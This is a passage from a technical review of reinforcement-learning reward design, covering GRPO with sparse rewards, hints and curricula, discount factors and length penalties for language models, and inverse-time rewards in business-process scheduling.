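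VinePPO failed because it credits each step with the difference between the model's success rates before and after that step, and both rates are zero if the model never finishes correctly. Progress Rewards had the same problem with its original prover. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard networks. These gave non-zero credit to roughly half of the steps or slightly more, but the model being trained still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model. Best-of-N fine-tuning puts very large negative weights on wrong answers when nearly all answers are wrong, which also led to repeated characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model stopped the repetition but did not produce any successes.

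Adding easier networks worked without any change to the algorithm. In the table, "5 × 5" means five branches of length five, and each mixture has equal parts. All runs used Dr. GRPO.

| Networks used in training | Result on the 10 × 10 task |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 only | No success |
| 10 × 10 and 2 × 5 | No improvement |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 2 | No improvement |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 5 | About 85% solved |
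| All four kinds | Learned to solve the task |

The model learned shortcuts from the two mixtures that failed. With only two branches to search, it learned to check two and then answer. With branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of links. The 5 × 5 networks required it to follow a branch to the end, go back and try another, as the hard task does. A model trained only on 5 × 5 networks solved about 65% of the 10 × 10 ones, which means that much of the skill carried over before the model had earned any reward on the hard task.

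With all four kinds included, the designer doesn't have to guess which one will help. However, the method was tested on only one artificial task with one small model, and it needs some related problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

### Easier problems can get in the way

Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% or 60% of the time. The model improved faster at first on the mixtures, but it levelled off at fewer hard problems solved than when it trained on the hard problems alone.

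They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of policy-gradient training to keep improving where it already earns reward instead of finding reward elsewhere. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, progress on the hard problem stalled when the easy one was unrelated to it. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the hard problem was still learned more slowly than when it was trained alone.

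The two studies differ in what a model could learn from the easier problems. The 5 × 5 networks required the same search procedure as the hard ones, while two arbitrary mathematics problems may have little in common. Training on the hard networks alone produced no successes, so adding easier ones could not disrupt any progress, whereas a model trained only on the hard mathematics problems eventually solved about 6% of them.

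Qu and colleagues also found that encouraging the model to explore did not help. They tried a bonus for more random word choices, and looser clipping to allow bigger updates after rare successes. Both made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding the model when at least one of several attempts succeeded did worse than ordinary training, much as Best-of-N fine-tuning had failed on the networks.

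### Partial credit and sudden progress

Partial credit can help if the model can earn it without a complete success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes coding tasks that the starting model never solved. Training first used the share of tests passed as the reward, so a program that passed three tests out of ten scored 0.3. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test during this warm-up, but it gave the model enough of a start to learn from an all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 updates and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Training on the share of tests passed alone soon levelled off.

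*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* proves that this pattern can arise when a training set jumps from short tasks to much longer ones. The model masters the short tasks, spends a long time with almost no reward on the longer ones, and then improves rapidly once successes become frequent enough to learn from. A flat reward curve therefore does not show whether training has failed or will improve later.

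Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, found that failed answers tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning on problems that the model later solved. Their method ranks the failures in an all-fail group by this early uncertainty and pushes the model away most strongly from those with the most, where it still has plausible alternatives. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved three more problems in one set of 30 competition problems (10.0 percentage points) and two more in another set of 30 (6.6 points).

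The evidence for the early signal is weaker than it looks, because a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts passed. A problem with a 1% chance of passing on each attempt would count as solved 47% of the time, so it could switch between unsolved and solved even if the model didn't change. In the more successful of the two training runs that Zhu and colleagues compared, 120 training problems became solved and 116 became unsolved.

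### Hints from a known solution

If a written solution is available, the designer can give the model part of it and have the model complete the rest. The reward stays the same, but the remaining task is shorter. On the clerk's 20-stage chain, starting halfway raises the chance of finishing from one in 1,048,576 to one in 1,024.

When all the model's answers to a problem failed, Liu and colleagues gave it the first quarter of the solution. If it kept failing, they increased this to half and then three quarters in later stages. Tested without hints, the trained model averaged 44.2% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for GRPO and 41.5% for GRPO with problems ordered from medium to hard.

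A hint can also be so generous that nearly every attempt succeeds, which makes the groups uniform again. To avoid this, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusted the length of the hint during training to keep the success rate near 50%, and withdrew hints over roughly the last fifth of training. With the same amount of training computation, this method achieved 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on unseen problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.6 times with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The comparison did not count the one-time computation used to measure the problems' difficulty.

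Liao and colleagues had the model turn the reference solution into a short plan and use it as a hint, but only after every attempt in a group had failed. This beat GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points on average across six mathematics benchmarks. Training took 2.3 times as long as with GRPO for the one model they timed, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. A faster version took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

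Hints help only if the model can later manage without them. Qu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns with hints carries over partly because models often revisit their reasoning, so an attempt without hints can reach a point that the model has already learned to continue from. In their experiments, a model trained on both hinted and unhinted versions of the hard problems solved about 10% more of them, measured over 16 attempts without hints.

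### Longer tasks and larger models

*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model repairs real software over many rounds of reading, editing and testing. One of the paper's models averaged 84 rounds per attempt. When every attempt at a task fails, the method uses a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, to pick a point in one failed attempt where it could have gone differently. The larger model writes three short continuations from that point, and the model in training tries to finish the task three times from each. The model in training then learns to imitate the continuations that led to at least one success, giving more weight to those that led to success more often.

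The table gives the share of training tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model solved.

| Difficulty | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with short continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 342 tasks | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Medium, 1,087 tasks | 0.5% | 10.9% | 24.8% |
| Hard, 1,771 tasks | 0.2% | 6.4% | 15.4% |

GRPO alone made some progress on the hard tasks because a few attempts succeeded by chance. Of the tasks that the model had failed at first, it solved 8.1% after GRPO alone and 18.9% with the short continuations. A method that used complete solutions from the larger model reached 15.9%, even though the larger model produced verified successes more often when it wrote complete solutions. The short continuations may have worked better because each one counts as useful only if the smaller model can finish the task from it.

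The short continuations helped a stronger model less. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software repairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 11.2% to 15.9% with GRPO and to 25.7% with the short continuations. A 9-billion-parameter model that started at 53.2% reached 58.4% with GRPO and 61.2% with the short continuations. For the weaker model, imitating complete solutions from the larger model before ordinary GRPO worked nearly as well, at 24.4%.

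### When the model already succeeds

GRPO can also stall when many attempts succeed. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do simple web tasks by clicking and typing. Before GRPO, the model had learned from examples and solved 49.1% of 55 test episodes. None of 18 GRPO runs with different settings reliably improved on this. The best run gained 3.6 percentage points, which was within chance variation, and higher learning rates reduced success to 33.3% and then to zero. An 8-billion-parameter model did not improve reliably either.

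Gan and colleagues attribute this to a difference between training and testing. During training, the model chose each word at random according to the words' probabilities, and it succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. In the tests, it always chose the most probable word, which already worked better. The researchers then picked ten tasks on which choosing at random did better than always choosing the most probable word. On these tasks, GRPO raised success from 20% to 42% with the same program and reward.

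Comparing the success rate of random choices with the model's current test score before training takes little compute and gives a rough idea of whether GRPO will help. The comparison is not conclusive, because training could in principle raise the first rate above the second. The study's main comparison had only 55 episodes, so it could not rule out a gain of up to about 11 points.

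## What does discounting do to a reward that comes late?

An undiscounted completion bonus gives the agent no reason to hurry, but a discount factor below 1 does. If a bonus of 1 arrives after a delay of T steps, its value at the start is

γ^T

which shrinks with every step. Some papers write γ^(T−1) because they start counting at the first reward. This multiplies all the values by the same constant, so it does not affect any comparison between them.

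Discounting can shrink a distant bonus to almost nothing. A bonus 1,000 steps away is multiplied by 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, at γ = 0.99, and by about 0.37 at γ = 0.999.

### The effective horizon

| γ | Effective horizon | Value after 10 steps | Value after 100 steps | Value after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
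| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … A bonus one effective horizon away keeps about 37% of its value, and a bonus five horizons away keeps less than 1%. Discounting has the same effect on the expected return as cancelling the task with probability 1−γ after every step. γ^T is then the probability that the task is not cancelled before a bonus T steps away, and 1/(1−γ) is the average number of steps before cancellation.

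The discount depends on the number of steps, which may not match the elapsed time. If each of the clerk's decisions is a step, an hour with 20 decisions shrinks the bonus more than an hour with two. A designer who wants to discount by time can use the elapsed hours as the exponent of the discount factor instead.

Discounting also weakens the learning signal. With REINFORCE, the size of an update is proportional to the return, so at γ = 0.99 a success after 1,000 steps produces an update about 23,000 times smaller than an immediate success. GRPO avoids this problem when only one attempt in a group succeeds, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the effect of the bonus's size.

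### When a quick gamble beats a reliable plan

Suppose a quick policy finishes in T₁ steps with probability p₁, and a slow one finishes in T₂ steps with the higher probability p₂. A failure earns 0. The quick policy has the higher discounted return when p₁γ^(T₁) > p₂γ^(T₂), which rearranges to

p₁/p₂ > γ^(T₂−T₁)

For a given γ, the success rate a quick policy needs to match a slower, reliable one depends only on the difference between their completion times. If the slow policy always succeeds in 100 steps and the quick one takes 10, the break-even success rate for the quick policy is γ^90. That is about 91% at γ = 0.999, about 40% at γ = 0.99, and about one success in 13,000 attempts at γ = 0.9.

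Taking logarithms gives the number of steps that a quick policy must save to make up for its failures:

T₂ − T₁ > ln(p₂/p₁) / ln(1/γ) ≈ ln(p₂/p₁) / (1−γ)

At γ = 0.999, saving 693 steps makes up for halving the chance of success. To choose γ, a designer who would give up at most 1% of successes to save 90 steps can solve γ^90 = 0.99, which gives γ ≈ 0.9999. When the finishing time T varies, the reward is discounted by the average of γ^T, so the agent slightly favors uncertain finishing times.

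### Success first, then speed

If γ is close enough to 1, the agent should never give up any success for speed. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise for tasks with a single reward of 1 for a correct result. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful attempts and H the maximum length. The discounted return is

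J = p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) + error

where the error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)². As γ approaches 1, the return approaches p, so the success rate decides between policies that differ in it. Length matters only between policies with the same success rate. The error bound is informative only when the effective horizon is much longer than the longest attempt. With answers of up to 2,048 tokens, the bound is 0.02 at γ = 0.9999 but 2.1 at γ = 0.999, which is more than the largest possible return.

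A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best one for every discount factor close enough to 1. Ayoub and colleagues proved that, in these tasks, every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts on average.

The table illustrates this with three policies. The careful policy always succeeds in three or four steps, needing the fourth 20% of the time. The dawdling policy also always succeeds in three or four steps, but needs the fourth 60% of the time. The hasty policy takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time.

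| Policy | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.95 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.794 | **0.893** | **1** |
| Dawdling | 0.761 | 0.875 | **1** |
| Hasty | **0.810** | 0.855 | 0.9 |

Without discounting, the careful and dawdling policies tie. At γ = 0.95 the careful policy is best, but at γ = 0.9 the hasty one beats it. The switch happens at about γ = 0.915. The careful policy is best for every γ between that value and 1, so it is Blackwell optimal.

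Any finite set of policies has a threshold for γ above which their ranking no longer changes. This is because each policy's return is a polynomial in γ, and two different polynomials cross only a finite number of times. A language model in training can set its probabilities in infinitely many ways, but if it always picks the most probable token when in use, it has only finitely many possible behaviours, and the theorem covers those.

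Ayoub and colleagues derive a bound on the theorem's threshold for γ, but it covers the worst case and is too strict to use. For a problem with ten combinations of state and time, no randomness and one starting point, it guarantees the right ranking only when γ is within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. In practice, they lower γ until training accuracy starts to fall. The theorem also describes only the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it.

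The same approximation works for a clerk who earns a bonus for each of N jobs. The return is close to N minus (1−γ) times the sum of the completion times, counted in steps. The clerk cannot change when jobs arrive, so maximising this return minimises the mean cycle time. This holds only if the clerk finishes every job and the whole run is short compared with the effective horizon. A run of 2,500 jobs takes at least 2,500 decisions, so γ would have to be 0.9999 or higher.

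### Shorter answers from language models

Nearly all software for training language models sets γ = 1, according to Yang and colleagues, who describe a lower value as a largely unexplored way to shorten answers. Ayoub and colleagues tested a lower value with GRPO. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning. They left the final answer's tokens out of K and did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

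They trained two models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
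| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

With a well-tuned discount, answers became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues chose the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering training accuracy. They also let the discounted models generate more attempts where necessary, so that models with and without discounting trained on a similar number of tokens.

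Phi-4, a larger model, shortened its answers by 33% to 43% on four other mathematics tests. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 61% on one and fell from 36.9% to 35.7% on another. A separate experiment varied γ with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened the answers, but values that were too low also reduced accuracy, as the break-even formula predicts.

### When the pressure for short answers is too strong

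Penalizing length can make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which a 1-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. After 50 updates, its average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The reward explains this decline. The average reward was about 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 at the start and about 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209 after 50 updates. Using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward by 0.245, which was more than the 0.183 lost through lower accuracy.

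A much weaker incentive can also lead to bad results. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. As with discounting, wrong answers received no bonus. Per token, the bonus favors short answers about as strongly as a discount factor of 0.99997 would. Two runs with different random seeds had very different results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

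| Updates | Run 1: accuracy | Run 1: tokens | Run 2: accuracy | Run 2: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6% | 4,678 | 87.8% | 2,778 |
| 800 | 87.0% | 2,977 | 67.8% | 970 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | 59.6% | 591 |

At 400 updates, the second run looked better, with much shorter answers and nearly the same accuracy. By the end of the run, its accuracy had fallen by 29 percentage points.

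This time, training moved the second model towards a collapsed policy that was worse under its own reward. Estimated roughly from the test results, the model's average reward was about 0.97 at the start, 1.05 after 400 updates and 0.76 at the end.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way GRPO scales its rewards. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, half with 1,000 tokens and half with 1,100. Their rewards differ by less than 0.004, but after division by the standard deviation the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. On problems that the model always solves, a tiny reward for brevity therefore has the same effect as a large one. The same calculation applies to γ^K, so moving γ closer to 1 does not weaken the pressure toward short answers in those groups. The advantages do not shrink as the lengths become similar. In a group of 16 they always stay below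 4, although Lee and colleagues describe them as growing without limit.

All eight rewards in the study that also varied continuously with the length of wrong answers led to collapse. The cause of these collapses is less clear, because the printed formula for some of these runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which does not fit the proposed explanation.

The study's remedy is to adjust the weight on brevity during training. The weight starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more. The target length also follows the recent average for correct answers. The resulting model had 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The study covered only one small model and few random seeds, so it does not show how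 often collapse occurs.

Other work also found that shortening answers is safe at first and harmful later. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that shorter answers in a group are more likely to be correct at the start of training but gradually lose this advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to compress its reasoning kept or slightly improved its accuracy on a competition test before collapsing. This happened at all four strengths of compression training, and the collapse came sooner at the higher ones.

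Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. To limit this risk, they penalize the model for moving away from a recent copy of itself, which they refresh periodically. Accuracy can fall quickly after a long stable period, so it helps to test regularly on separate problems and keep earlier versions of the model.

### The discount that most programs leave out

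Many policy-gradient programs do not follow the gradient of the discounted return. That gradient is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γ^t · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here E means the average over attempts, and t is the number of steps since the start. Q already discounts the rewards that follow each decision. The outer factor γ^t gives later decisions less weight, because their effects come later in the episode. Most programs include the discount inside Q but leave out γ^t.

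With a single bonus at step T, Q contributes γ^(T−t) and the outer factor contributes γ^t. Their product is γ^T, so every decision in the attempt gets equal credit. Without the outer factor, later decisions get more credit; at γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the first gets about 0.00004 and the last nearly 1. The language-model experiments of Ayoub and colleagues avoid this mismatch by multiplying the reward for the whole answer by γ^K and giving every token the same credit.

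At γ = 0.99, the factor γ^t reduces the weight of a decision at step 500 to 0.7% of the first decision's weight, so the agent would learn very little from the later part of each attempt. This is a practical reason to leave the factor out for tasks such as clerical work, where the employer usually cares as much about the afternoon's jobs as the morning's.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) proved that the update without the outer factor need not be the gradient of any function. Its example is like the clerk's chain with only two stages. Each stage has its own parameter, and the agent makes the right choice with probability p₁ at the first stage and p₂ at the second. It earns 1 if both choices are right.

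| Update | Change in stage 1's parameter | Change in stage 2's parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted gradient | p₁(1−p₁)p₂ | p₁p₂(1−p₂) |
| Discounted gradient | γ · p₁(1−p₁)p₂ | γ · p₁p₂(1−p₂) |
| Discounted, without the outer factor | γ · p₁(1−p₁)p₂ | p₁p₂(1−p₂) |

The last row combines half of one gradient with half of the other. If it were the gradient of some function, the effect of the first parameter on the second change would equal the effect of the second parameter on the first change. The two effects differ by (1−γ) · p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂), which is positive whenever γ is below 1, so in that case the row is not the gradient of any function. The mismatch is harmless in this example because both changes still make success more likely.

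### How the update can lead to the worst policy

In a second example from Nota and Thomas, the mismatch is harmful. The agent makes two choices that matter, and the second choice leads to a third reward.

| Choice each time | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | +100 | +99 |
| B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

A single parameter sets the probability of choosing A in every state, and γ = 0, so each decision counts only its immediate reward. A is better than B by 2 at the first choice but worse by 4 at the second. The true discounted gradient depends only on the first choice, so it favours A. Without the outer factor, both choices have the same weight, so the combined update always moves towards B.

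The agent eventually chooses B almost every time. Its discounted return approaches −1 and its undiscounted return approaches −99, the lowest possible value of each. The updates are exact, so they involve no sampling noise. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and note that the same failure can occur in longer problems with γ = 0.99 or higher.

They also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight, including PPO, leave out the outer factor, and only one of the original papers mentions this. The proof covers the plain update with exact values, so it does not necessarily apply to a complete algorithm such as PPO, which reuses a fixed batch of data and clips its updates.

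### How much the missing factor matters

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) later gave a more favourable account of the same update, treating it as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient with an error of at most a constant times 1−γ. In the two-stage example, the change in the first parameter is only 1% too small at γ = 0.99. The harmful example uses γ = 0, where 1−γ, and so the error bound, is largest.

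Nota also proved that if γ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the learning rate falls, the undiscounted gradient approaches zero. Training then settles on a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy overall. The constant in the error bound can be very large for long tasks, so the result does not guarantee that a fixed value such as 0.99 is safe.

The harmful example depends on states sharing parameters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the usual update reaches the highest possible discounted return if each state has its own parameters and any state can be the starting one. In that case, leaving out γ^t changes how fast the policy improves in each state but not the direction. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update that improves the policy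 in one state can make it worse in another. In their experiments with neural networks, the usual update could improve the policy faster than the corrected one at lower values of γ, although the corrected update was faster at first in some settings.

Discounting can help even when the designer has no interest in speed. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained PPO on simulated robots without the outer factor and scored it by the undiscounted return. They tried five values of γ from 0.95 to 1, and the best was always below 1. A lower γ makes the critic's targets less noisy because distant rewards count for less. It also seems to give the critic an easier function to learn. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the critic's targets over extra simulated actions, which should have reduced noise, performance at γ = 1 dropped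 sharply in four of six tasks.

They also built tasks in which the reward changed sign partway through the episode, so that what the agent learned from late steps was the opposite of what it needed early on. The update with the outer factor did better on these tasks. A clerk whose jobs follow the same rules all day doesn't have this conflict and can usually leave the factor out. If the right choice changes during the day, both versions of the update are worth testing.

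## What does an agent learn when its reward is the inverse of the time taken?

With the inverse-time reward, 1/(1+T) on completion, the pressure for speed comes from the reward itself rather than from a discount factor.

### Why designers chose it

This reward comes from research on scheduling office work. An earlier scheduler received +1 for every completed job, however long the job took. *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes* aimed for short cycle times as well. Because an agent maximises its reward, the paper used 1/(1 + cycle time), which is larger for faster jobs. The 1 in the denominator keeps rewards from exploding. Without it, a job finished in 0.001 time units would give a reward of 1,000. The reward is also always positive, so an agent cannot do best by finishing nothing, as it can with a completion penalty.

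PPO often learned well from this reward. In one simulated process, where a worker was very slow at one activity, jobs took 11.5 time units on average under PPO, compared with 20.8 when the longest-waiting job always went first and 21.2 with random assignments. On three larger processes, the agent's mean cycle time averaged 12.7% lower than the best alternative's. Meneghello, Middelhuis and colleagues (2024) used the same reward in simulations of real businesses in *Optimizing Resource Allocation Policies in Real-World Business Processes*. The doctoral thesis *Resource Allocation in Business Processes with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers this line of work, reports an average reduction of 45% in those simulations.

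Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward in *SCALE*, where they trained a policy with PPO to assign AI agents' tool calls to servers. The main part of the reward is e^(−τ), where τ is the time a server needs to execute the task. They chose it because it stays between 0 and 1, gives a stronger incentive for fast assignments and keeps rewards at a similar size across large and small tasks.

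### A discount for an unknown risk

Psychologists and economists also use this formula, 1/(1+kT), and call it hyperbolic discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) reports that it is a better description than γ^T of how humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons value delayed rewards.

The two formulas are closely related. γ^T corresponds to a known, constant risk of cancellation, and Fedus and colleagues repeat a derivation by Sozou (1998) for a risk that is constant but unknown. If the cancellation rate λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving until T is

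∫ (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λT) dλ = 1/(1+kT)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. The inverse-time reward has k = 1, which corresponds to losing half of all jobs within the first time unit. A job that survives for long probably had a low risk all along, so further delay costs it less. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, calculate that one more step multiplies the value by 1/2 at the start but by 10/11 after nine steps. The agent is therefore as impatient as one with γ = 0.5 about a new job, and as patient as one with γ = 0.99 about a job that has waited 99 steps.

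### A higher reward for slower work

The inverse-time reward does not rank policies by their mean cycle time. Middelhuis and colleagues give an example with two pairs of jobs:

| Cycle times | Mean | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 1/2 + 1/11 = 13/22 ≈ 0.59 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

The slower pair earns 77% more. An agent that finished one job in a single step and abandoned the other would still earn 1/2, more than it would get for finishing both in five steps.

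This happens because the graph of 1/(1+T) is convex: it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Speeding up a fast job therefore gains more than slowing down another job loses. Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about convex functions, gives

average of 1/(1+T) ≥ 1/(1 + average of T)

with equality only if T never varies. For times close to their mean μ, with variance σ², the average reward is approximately

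1/(1+μ) + σ²/(1+μ)³

so the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Only a reward that falls in a straight line ranks policies by their mean time in every case. But a straight line that slopes downwards eventually drops below zero. If there is no limit on how long a job can take, a reward that always falls with time and always stays positive must misrank some policies.

The reward of Xu and colleagues has the same problem. Two tasks with execution times of 1 and 5 earn a total of 0.37, while two tasks with times of 2 earn only 0.27, even though their mean time is shorter. Xu and colleagues say their reward is aligned with the mean response time but not strictly equivalent to it, because it also contains other penalties. The two also differ because the reward is a curved function of execution time and leaves out the time a task spends waiting for a server.

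### Gambling on the finishing time

Discounted bonuses are also convex in time. Economists see the same effect in time lotteries, where the prize is fixed but the payment date is random. In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) point out that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer a random payment date to a fixed one with the same average delay.

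Suppose one policy always finishes in 10 steps, and another takes either 5 or 15 with equal probability. The mean is 10 for both.

| Reward | Always 10 steps | 5 or 15 steps | Gain from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^T | 0.9044 | 0.9055 | 0.1% |
| 0.9^T | 0.349 | 0.398 | 14% |
| 1/(1+T) | 0.091 | 0.115 | 26% |

A designer can make the effect negligible by moving γ closer to 1, but 1/(1+T) has no such setting.

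Most people do not have this preference for uncertainty. In an experiment with real payments, DeJarnette and colleagues found that almost all participants made choices that contradicted it. An agent trained with either reward may therefore accept more variation in finishing times than its designer would.

### New jobs before old ones

Convexity also affects the order in which an agent should serve a queue. Vasicek (1977), in *An Inequality for the Variance of Waiting Time*, compared queueing rules that ignore how long each job will take to serve. Among these rules, the average of any convex function of the waiting time is highest when the newest job goes first and lowest when the oldest goes first. Since 1/(1+T) is convex, serving the newest job first earns the highest average reward.

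Yet these rules all have the same mean waiting time. Vasicek's inequality applies to convex functions, and a straight line is convex whether it slopes up or down, so no rule can have a higher mean than another. The reward therefore makes the agent strongly prefer some policies to others that are equally good by the designer's objective.

*LIFO-Backpressure Achieves Near Optimal Utility-Delay Tradeoff* (Huang, Moeller and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that shows how strong the preference can be. Two data packets arrive at the start and one more arrives in every later time slot, while the system sends one packet per slot. If the system sends the oldest packet first, the first packet takes one slot and every other packet takes two. If it sends the newest first, every packet takes one slot except one of the original pair, which never leaves.

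Suppose arrivals stop after 2,500 packets and the system then clears the queue. The total delay is 4,999 slots whether the system serves the oldest or the newest packet first, but the inverse-time rewards total about 833 for oldest first and about 1,250 for newest first. The 50% increase comes entirely from making one packet wait 2,500 slots.

Other work reaches the same conclusion by treating lost reward as a cost. The cost of a delay T is then 1 − 1/(1+T), or T/(1+T), a concave function that rises quickly and then levels off. *From FIFO to LIFO* (2016) proves that the ranking of queueing rules for convex functions reverses for concave ones, so serving the newest job first has the lowest cost. *Primal-dual and dual-fitting analysis of online scheduling algorithms for generalized flow-time problems* (2015) also finds this rule optimal for concave costs, provided all jobs have the same ratio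 of importance to size and each part of a job incurs its cost separately.

Designers sometimes accept this outcome, though it would be hard to defend for loan applications. Huang and colleagues deliberately give up a small share of packets to speed up the rest, and cite earlier experiments in which up to 98% of the traffic got through with delays about 100 times shorter.

### Little to gain from speeding up slow jobs

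The slope of the inverse-time reward is −1/(1+T)², so the incentive to save time shrinks quickly as T grows. The table compares this reward with a discounted bonus and a cost of 1 per step.

| Improvement | Gain with 1/(1+T) | Gain with 0.99^T | Gain with a cost of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 steps to 1 | 0.167 | 0.010 | 1 |
| From 20 steps to 10 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 10 |
| From 60 steps to 50 | 0.0032 | 0.058 | 10 |
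| From 1,010 steps to 1,000 | 0.000010 | 0.000004 | 10 |

Cutting a job from 60 steps to 50 saves ten times as much time as cutting one from 2 steps to 1, but raises the reward by only about one fiftieth as much. If the returns are equally noisy in both cases, the agent needs roughly 2,700 times as many attempts to detect the smaller gain. Random variation in a few short jobs can easily hide a real improvement in the long ones.

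GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the signal when all the attempts at one job take between 50 and 60 steps, but it does not help a clerk whose return adds up the rewards from many short and long jobs. At very long delays, the inverse-time reward gives a larger gain than 0.99^T, as the last row shows, though both gains are tiny.

### The agent that served only one queue

The N-system is a simulated process in which these properties caused serious trouble. Each arriving job needs one of two activities, I or J, with equal probability. One employee can do both activities, and the other can do only J. Only the first employee can serve the jobs waiting for I, so a good policy keeps some of that employee's time free for them.

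In *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes*, the agent learned to assign only J and to postpone when J was unavailable. Jobs that needed J finished quickly and earned high rewards, while the queue for I kept growing. When Middelhuis and colleagues later trained PPO with the same reward, the mean cycle time in this process was more than 300 times that of the best policy.

An agent might never return to the neglected queue because finishing an old job earns so little reward. Suppose a job for I has waited 100 time units and needs 3 more to finish. Completing it earns 1/104, or about 0.01. If this makes a job for J take 6 time units instead of 3, the agent loses 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.11. Serving the old job therefore increases the expected total reward only if the chance of delaying a job for J in this way is below about 9%. The reward for the old job shrinks as it waits,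 which gives the agent even less reason to serve it.

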